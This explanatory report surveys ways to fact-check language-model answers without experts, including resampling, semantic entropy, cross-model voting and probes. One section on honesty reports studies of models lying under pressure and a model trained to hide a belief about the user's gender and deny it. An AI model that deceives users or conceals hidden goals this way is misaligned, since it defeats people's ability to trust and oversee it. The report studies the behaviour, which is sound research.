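# Fact-checking a model's outputs without human expertise: proposed strategies and their reliability

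## What does it mean to check a model without an expert?

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes a reply to whatever text a person gives it. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that they have become harder to notice as models have improved. Older programs tended to produce obvious nonsense, while a modern one makes its errors in the same fluent prose as everything else. A specialist can often spot them anyway. Checking a model without human expertise means using some other signal to look for errors when no specialist is available. A reader might ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes, ask a different model, compare the answer with documents, or run it through a proof checker. Researchers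 with access to the model's inner workings can also look there for traces of truth or falsehood. In this report, a check is any such procedure that scores an output as likely true or likely false.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics to five AI agents, meaning models that can also write and run code and, in one version of the test, search the web. One problem asks for a single number, the Page time of a "black string" in a four-dimensional spacetime (roughly, when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing). Two of the agents, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, got it wrong because they took formulas from a relevant published paper without adapting them from five dimensions to four. Someone outside the field has no way to tell their numbers from the right one.

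An author of that published paper needed about a day to work out the correct answer. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before today's agents existed, only a few other people could have done it, each taking several days. They also doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced answers for under $3 each on average, so answers can accumulate much faster than qualified people can check them.

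The markers make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first scored Astra as wrong on several problems it had solved. When they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in every one of these cases. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. However, they rechecked problems where Astra disagreed with the answer key, so an error shared by both could have gone unnoticed, and some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

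For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors on six published physics benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with reference answers. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution and 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. These proportions don't carry over to ordinary use, because for four of the six benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been scored as wrong, and a good model "fails" a broken question every time. The team had the expertise to review only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a research-level benchmark. Physics at least has definite answers.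 *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that specialists working unaided in their own fields were right only 60.8% of the time on claims from long research reports.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

A check can work well on one kind of error and be useless on another, so it helps to separate the kinds of error before looking at methods.

An unstable guess is a wrong answer that changes when someone asks again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, the model names at random either the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, or KRAS G12D, which is not.

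A stable mistake is a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly and confidently, and judges to be right. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about vacuum diagrams in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to find three symmetry factors and add them. In all four attempts, it found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. Anyone who treated agreement between the attempts as evidence of correctness would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Common misconceptions in the training text can also produce stable mistakes.

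A known falsehood contradicts something the model represents as true or says is true elsewhere. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to act on a hidden belief that the user is female and to deny it when asked. One of these models used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information, although its written reasoning had just stated that the user was female.

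The remaining kind is an answer to a question beyond the model's ability. One problem in TheoPhysEval is to find a differential equation of at most five terms that would generate a given curve. The recorded solution used fractional derivatives and a time delay, and none of the five agents found any equation that fitted. Other questions are out of reach because they have no factual answer. To test how checks handle these, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value statements. They wanted a check to score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political statements in between.

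These kinds overlap. A model that is out of its depth may guess differently each time or settle on one wrong answer. The curve problem was perhaps not wholly beyond Astra, which guessed in a separate chat that the equation needed fractional derivatives and delays but then failed to find the right parameters. A refusal can also be wrong, as when Astra, without web access, rejected two solvable problems as impossible. The distinction still helps predict what a remedy can do. For sotorasib, a remedy has to pick out the right answer from the model's replies, whereas none of the five agents' replies about the curve was correct.

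### Honesty and accuracy

Known falsehoods need a separate word, because detecting them is a different job from checking facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything else. A model is inaccurate when that belief is false. It lies when it makes a statement that contradicts the belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. (They build the intent into their test scenarios and don't check for it separately.)

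To tell honesty from accuracy, the researchers asked each model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt put the model under pressure, for instance by having it write a press statement for which the truth was inconvenient. Neutral prompts then asked for the fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts two indirect questions tested whether the answer held up. A mismatch between the pressured statement and the neutral answers counted as a lie, whether or not the statement was true. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, more computing power in training went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical ordering) and lower honesty (−0.60). Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

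A lie detector compares a statement with what the model believes, while a fact-checker compares it with the world. Even a perfect lie detector therefore passes every mistake the model consistently believes. If a model wrongly but consistently believes that sotorasib targets G12D and says so, the lie detector should pass the answer and a fact-checker should reject it. If the same model named G12C under pressure, the lie detector should flag a true statement. Lie detectors are also hard to test, because the tester needs evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It would be lying only if it still represented the sky as blue, but it might instead have come to believe the claim or learned the sentence as a reflex.

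### Labels, activations and where human knowledge gets in

A label marks an answer as correct or incorrect. It can come from a person, an answer key, or another model. Labels are used to train a check and to measure how well it works, and a method that doesn't need them for training usually still needs them for measurement.

Many checks use only the text a model writes. Others use its activations (also called hidden states), which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as truth, from those numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training it means finding good weights. Probes are appealing partly because a model may contain information that its output leaves out. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent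 knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problem.

Even methods with names like "unsupervised" usually rely on some human knowledge. This is most explicit in easy-to-hard generalization, where researchers train a check on easy questions with known answers and hope that it works on hard ones. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then tried it on maths solutions.

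Canavan and colleagues' label-free probes also relied on known answers, though less obviously. Such a probe can sort statements into two groups without indicating which group is the true one, so they chose whichever direction scored better. They also chose which layer of the network to read based on how well one probing method did there on an ordinary maths dataset. Both choices require an answer key, so someone working on a subject without one could not make them in the same way, even though they use little information (a single bit for the direction).

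People also supply knowledge through prompts. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label its own training examples without any outside labels. Training on these labels matched or beat training on human labels. But people still wrote the task description and supplied the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. The method also did not work when the desired judgement was not already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of a personal preference for poems about the sun, which the model would have no way to discover.

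A check that looks things up also relies on the knowledge of whoever wrote the documents, and Alansari and Luqman note how sensitive such checks are to the quality of those documents. Human knowledge is least visible when it enters through another model's labels. Ren and colleagues used a model to work out what each reply was asserting, and when they redid 150 examples by hand, the final verdicts agreed only 86.4% of the time, even though the task mostly required careful reading. "Expert-free" therefore generally means that no expert looks at the particular answer being checked, though experts may well have been involved earlier.

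### Reading a check's score

Calibration is one of several measures papers use to report the quality of a check. It describes how closely the check's stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a check assigns an 80% chance of being right to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. *HalluScan* (2026) uses ten bins. For an example with two bins, suppose 600 answers carry 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, while 400 carry 60% confidence and 60% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. A check that gave every answer the overall average accuracy as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated,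 but it would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a check separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the check ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) recommends it for comparing models with different error rates.

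A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often the model is wrong, as well as the check's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers. It flags 40 errors and 95 correct answers, so fewer than a third of its 135 flags point to a real error. The other 865 answers pass, including 10 that are wrong. If the check had the same rates on a harder subject, where 300 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 240 errors and 70 correct answers, so more than three-quarters of its flags would point to a real error. But 60 of the 690 answers that passed would be wrong.

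| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 300 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135, of which 40 wrong | 310, of which 240 wrong |
| Passed | 865, of which 10 wrong | 690, of which 60 wrong |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Chance that a passed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The AUROC is 0.85 in both columns (for a check that only says yes or no, it is the average of the 80% of errors caught and the 90% of correct answers passed). But a pass means something quite different in each column, and a reader with no knowledge of the subject, who most needs the check, is also unlikely to know which column applies. Precision and recall show some of this difference. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30% in the first column, and recall is the share of errors caught, 80% in both. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives a stark example from a task of finding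 the exact word-piece where a hallucination begins. Only about 2.4% of word-pieces are such starting points. One detector had an AUROC of 0.900, which looks excellent, but scored only 0.330 on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

The arithmetic above also treats the 50 wrong answers as interchangeable. Suppose the check is to ask the model again, and that 40 of the wrong answers are guesses that change from one attempt to the next, while 10 are mistakes the model repeats every time. The check then misses those 10, and running it more times will not catch them.

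## Does a wrong answer change when the model is asked again?

The simplest check to set up is to ask the same question again. A model that has learned a fact should give it every time, while a model that hasn't learned it has to make up an answer, and may give a different one on the next attempt. *HalluScan* gives this as the reasoning behind a family of checks.

Answers can differ because a model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it gives every word-piece in its vocabulary a score. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a formula divides these scores by a number called the temperature and turns them into probabilities. The program then draws the next word-piece using those probabilities. Suppose two names are the only real candidates and one scores a point higher than the other. The program picks the leading name about 73% of the time at a temperature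 of 1, and about 88% of the time at 0.5. Many programs can also be set to take the top-scoring word-piece every time, which is called greedy decoding. Asking again then reveals almost nothing.

### Voting

Self-consistency voting asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The share of attempts that gave that answer can serve as a confidence score. If 40 of 50 attempts end in option B, the vote returns B with an agreement of 0.8. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that researchers introduced the vote to raise accuracy, and that using agreement to measure confidence is a further step.

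Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five independent attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding more attempts will lower that further.

On hard questions, asking a model several times and taking its most common answer can often lower accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment by Bahuguna on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another. On easier questions, voting may have few errors to correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested it on 1,037 questions from the American law school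 admission test. Voting never overturned a correct first answer from GPT-5, but it corrected only 18 wrong ones. On a separate test of 77 questions, it corrected none of GPT-5's errors. The paper attributes this to leading models making the same few errors in all five attempts.

### From counting answers to comparing meanings

A program can count votes only if the answers are short. SelfCheckGPT (2023) extends the idea to longer text. The user has the model write the passage again several times and compares each sentence of the original with the new versions. Sentences that the new versions contradict get a high score, meaning they are likely to be false. If a biography gives someone's birthplace as Leeds and three new versions give Hull, Cork and Leeds, that sentence looks suspicious even if everything else matches. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) lists several ways to make the comparison,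 including counting shared runs of words and asking questions about each version.

Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so semantic entropy counts meanings instead of comparing words. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a version in which a program samples several answers and sorts them into groups one at a time. The program compares each answer with a representative of every group formed so far, using a second model to check whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers belong together only if each follows from the other. "She was born in Lyon" and "Lyon is her birthplace" therefore share a group, while "She was born in France" goes into a separate one because it doesn't imply that she was born in Lyon.

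The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.90 nats. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. This is true whether the answers are right or wrong, because the formula does not use the correct answer.

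| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapted the score to individual claims. A program sorts 25 fresh answers into those that support the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither, then calculates the entropy over these three groups. But if all 25 answers contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, so the claim looks as safe as one that all 25 support.

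Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024, in the study that supplied the sotorasib example. If the model splits its answers evenly between the two protein variants, the entropy is 0.69, and the check can detect the inconsistency. The method also worked on new kinds of questions. But the researchers claimed only that it detects confabulations, their word for unstable guesses that can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). They did not claim that it detects misconceptions the model repeats every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting a subset of hallucinations.

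### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. In a method called P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. This requires access to the model's probabilities. A user who can see only the model's text can instead use stated confidence, which means asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

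Ding compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance. Ding could extract a usable number for stated confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions. On 50 competition mathematics problems, only 3 gave usable numbers, and these were nearly the same, averaging 92% on problems the model mostly got wrong.

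*HalluScan* found the opposite ordering with very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network). Self-evaluation reached an AUROC of 0.688 and self-consistency 0.638, while semantic entropy gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The best signal therefore seems to depend on the model and the questions, which is a problem for someone who can't mark any answers to find out which to use. Asking for a probability also offers little protection against stable mistakes, which the model by definition rates as correct.

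### Mistakes that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a model's wrong greedy answer as a "self-consistent" error only if 15 more sampled answers to the same question all mean the same thing as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these errors and 0.88 for the rest. The first figure could hardly have been much higher, because when every sample agrees the entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, and a correct answer can at best tie with the error. More informatively, self-consistent errors did not become rarer as models grew.

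*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each factual question three times. One model answered baseball all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, though the correct answer is football. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but never Ennio Morricone, the correct answer. Disagreement between the three answers separated varying errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUROCs for repeated errors were 0.34 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance level.

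Since the researchers had used agreement to sort the errors, they also tried two other measures of variation, based on the words and the meaning of the full responses. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but stayed positive for every model and dataset. In a stricter test, they sorted errors using one set of samples and scored them using another. The gap remained on two of three datasets, but on the third it nearly disappeared under one of the two measures. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to catch, though the difference is smaller than it first appeared.

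How common repeated errors are depends on the model and on how one decides that two answers match. Under Darshan and colleagues' main matching rule, repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for three of the models and 16% to 30% for the fourth. Requiring each answer to imply the other lowered all of these shares, in one case from 65% to 20%. The same question can also produce different kinds of error in different models, so one can't tell from the question alone whether asking again will help. Asked for Dickens's final, unfinished novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong answers.

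### How much is high agreement worth?

In Ding's much larger main study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Agreement among the repeated answers correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59).

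The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement among its repeated answers on the science questions, where agreement was least informative about correctness. Agreement was 0.8 or more on 77% of GPQA entries (an entry is one participant's 50 answers to one question), and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Across all entries, 52% of majority answers were wrong, so high agreement made a wrong answer only slightly less likely.

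There is reason to be careful with these numbers, because participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys. When Ding reran 48 questions on a known version, the average agreement was the same, 0.89. The results also may not apply to current models, which reason at length before answering, because GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that doesn't. But Ding's small check on newer models that do reason found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

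Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why wrong answers agree. For each question, they estimated which wrong answers the model favoured, using only the other participants' runs. They then simulated votes by drawing each one independently from these preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. So a steady preference for a particular wrong answer can account for most of the false consensus, and taking more samples only measures that preference more precisely. Agreement still carried some information, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. Zhang and colleagues call it graded evidence and warn against treating it as certification.

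Such preferences may come partly from how developers train models. A "base" model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of replies people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this further training, on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted an error as confident if the model had given the word-pieces of its answer a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after the further training, rising from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on the base models to 0.51 on the further-trained ones.

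The researchers then took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of two trained models, each given with at least 0.95 confidence. Self-consistency over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for the other, which is close to guessing. The test is deliberately hard, since answers with such high probabilities will mostly repeat whether they are right or wrong, but these are the answers that a person relying on confidence would be most inclined to accept. The paper's tables also give inconsistent values for some basic counts (the Mistral base model has 97 confident errors in one and 63 in another), so the exact multiples are less trustworthy than the direction of the differences.

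Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It can also make them less common. When Ding's participants had GPT-4.1 mini reason step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement GPQA answers fell from 39% to 28%. A model that reasons may therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones may be harder to find by asking again.

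### Changing the question

One response is to vary more than the random seed. On multiple-choice questions, a model that picks the same letter every time can still pick a different answer when the options are reordered. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models also chose option D less often than chance would predict, whatever its content. Shuffling therefore exposed some guesses that had looked like stable answers.

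*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) applied this idea to 16 older models by shuffling answer options, reordering the worked examples in a prompt, or paraphrasing questions. On a medical benchmark, one Llama 2 model changed its answer to 60% of the questions depending on the prompt. This didn't show in its overall accuracy, which stayed at about 35% because the gains and losses cancelled out.

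However, rewording, like resampling, can miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. One question in that benchmark concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer, but the instruction-trained version chose tetracycline every time. The right answer was amoxicillin, and tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy.

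Ganesh and colleagues also tested what detectors respond to. They took four simple detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, and compared each one's average scores for correct and incorrect answers across the 16 models. They then compared its average scores for questions where the answer stayed the same when the prompt changed and questions where it didn't. Over three benchmarks, the difference between correct and incorrect answers was statistically significant in only 6 of 12 comparisons, while the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant in 11. The detectors tracked consistency more than correctness. This fits with the other experiments, although comparing averages can't show how well a detector would do on individual answers, and the study covered only multiple-choice questions and basic methods.

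Another approach is to ask about related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They suspected that a model is more likely to keep a correct answer under such pressure if it also gets related facts right, and they built a score called neighbor-consistency belief to measure this. The score is the model's accuracy on the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of its accuracy on each related question. If the model always gets the main question right, and gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is about 0.77.

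Facts with high scores held up better. When a misleading peer spoke first, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the highest-scoring third or so of the facts and by 28.8% on the lowest-scoring third. But the formula needs the correct answers to all the questions, and the stress tests covered only facts that the model already answered correctly. The tests therefore show which correct answers are fragile, but not whether the score can find wrong ones. A non-expert could ask related questions and look for contradictions without an answer key, though Xu and colleagues tested a different check. Their first result also suggests that users who argue with a model to see whether it backs down, a common habit, may talk it out of a correct answer.

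### Looking at the leftover probability

Sampling a model's answers loses some information about its probabilities. If the model gives one word-piece a probability of 0.96, nearly every sample will contain it, whether the remaining 0.04 is on a single alternative or spread over thousands. Final-layer entropy measures this spread directly. In Huang and colleagues' test on answers with at least 0.95 confidence, it had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 on the two models for which self-consistency was near chance.

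That improvement is modest in use. When the researchers discarded the fifth of high-confidence answers with the highest entropy, accuracy among the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for one model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for the other. Discarding the answers with the lowest average probability worked equally well. Darshan and colleagues got comparable results using internal signals from two diffusion models, which fill in a passage gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Signals from a single run detected repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines word-level probabilities with semantic entropy and still reports that consistently confident errors are difficult to identify. All these methods need probabilities or internal signals that a chat window doesn't normally show. Trained probes can use signals from deeper in the network, but they raise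 separate problems about what they have been trained to detect.

### Deciding where to spend more checking

The most modest proposal is to use agreement between answers to allocate effort rather than to judge whether an answer is correct. Gao and colleagues estimate that these checks often take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, although their method of reusing computation from earlier samples makes generation up to three times faster. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus appeared reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate.

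Questions with low agreement can be passed on to something stronger, but this works only if the second stage is better at those particular questions. When Ding simulated passing them from smaller GPT-4.1 models to the full one, accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question.

Someone who can reliably check only some of the answers, for example with a few hours of a specialist's time, could use agreement to choose which ones to check. In Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, about 23 out of 100 entries have an agreement below 0.8, and roughly 15 of those are wrong. Checking only those 23 would miss about 37 wrong answers among the other 77.

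## Can other models catch the error?

Asking one model the same question many times mostly measures which answers that model tends to give. A different model was trained differently and on partly different text, so it may not have the same tendencies. If one model repeatedly answers that Masahito Noto plays baseball and three others answer football, the reader has a reason to doubt the first answer that resampling the first model would not have provided.

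Researchers have tried three ways of using other models. The simplest is to count votes. Peer prediction scores each model's answer by how well it helps to predict the others' answers. A third approach has models argue before a less knowledgeable judge.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one model's mistake on a question doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. The majority is right when three, four or five models are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote is right about 84% of the time. If the five models all make their mistakes on the same questions, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

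Real panels fall somewhere between these cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out what a partial overlap costs. In its mathematical model, success on a question depends partly on a factor that all the language models share and partly on chance that differs from one to the next. Let α be the accuracy of each language model and ρ the correlation that the shared factor creates. Even with an unlimited number of voters, the majority is then wrong with probability

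Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 70% and a ρ of 0.5, this comes to about 23%. An endless supply of such models would vote correctly 77% of the time, which is worse than five independent ones.

Another way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent voters a panel is equivalent to. A common formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured r for small models making rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two guesses from the same model and at 0.59 between guesses from different models. By the formula, thirty guesses from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent guesses, and using different models raises that only to 1.65.

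### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models did so about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

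Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the study will count that as a shared error. This would also make accurate models look more alike than they are. The physics reviews by Ansari and colleagues give reason to doubt that such questions are rare. But faulty keys can't easily explain the whole pattern, since weaker models also agreed on wrong answers far more often than expected by chance.

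*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The remaining agreement still rose as models became more capable.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges that marked other models' answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers explain that a judge with a mistaken belief will mark the same mistake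 as correct in another model's answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

Those studies used models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models could pick the better of two responses, and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On one dataset, each of these three was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three together are worth 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another, so mixing companies made little difference.

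Errors overlapped much less between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote wasn't always more accurate than that of the three leading models alone. On the first dataset it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the leading models, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

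### Why a single correlation is not enough

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that voting can't succeed on a question every model gets wrong, and proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often this happens. For example, suppose two panels of three models each answer four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in panel A | Models that are wrong in panel B |
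|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | First |
| 2 | First and third | Second |
| 3 | Second and third | Third |
| 4 | None | All three |

In both panels, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair of models shares exactly one error, so the accuracies and pairwise correlations are identical. But the majority is right on only one question in panel A, compared with three in panel B. In panel A, at least one model answers each question correctly, so a reader who knew which model to trust on each question could get full marks. That reader would still miss panel B's fourth question, because every model gets it wrong.

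Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, more than twice what their pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems could have faulty reference answers. On graduate-level science questions that models had to answer in their own words, every model failed on the same 12.7%. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one.

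*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Someone without an answer key may find it hard to "use the best model," though, because finding out which model is best at Colombian law requires questions with known answers. A vote among several models at least protects a reader from relying only on one of the worst.

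### Cleverer ways of counting

A vote could in principle do better by giving some answers more weight than others. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families. The questions, each with two possible answers, included 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 on future events and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures, and the pooled panel had 125 votes per question.

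The researchers compared five rules, including a plain majority vote. Two others used the models' stated confidence, either by taking the single most confident answer or by weighting each vote by its confidence. A fourth weighted each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be.

The fifth rule, Surprisingly Popular, can overrule a majority. It asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of respondents wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins.

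The Surprisingly Popular rule works only if a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted. Language models rarely formed such a minority. On the 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. An appendix to the paper claims large gains from the rule on these same questions, but the rule's scores for individual models, between 8% and 29%, are consistent with the main text. The scores are so far below 50% partly because the exam's developers had screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer.

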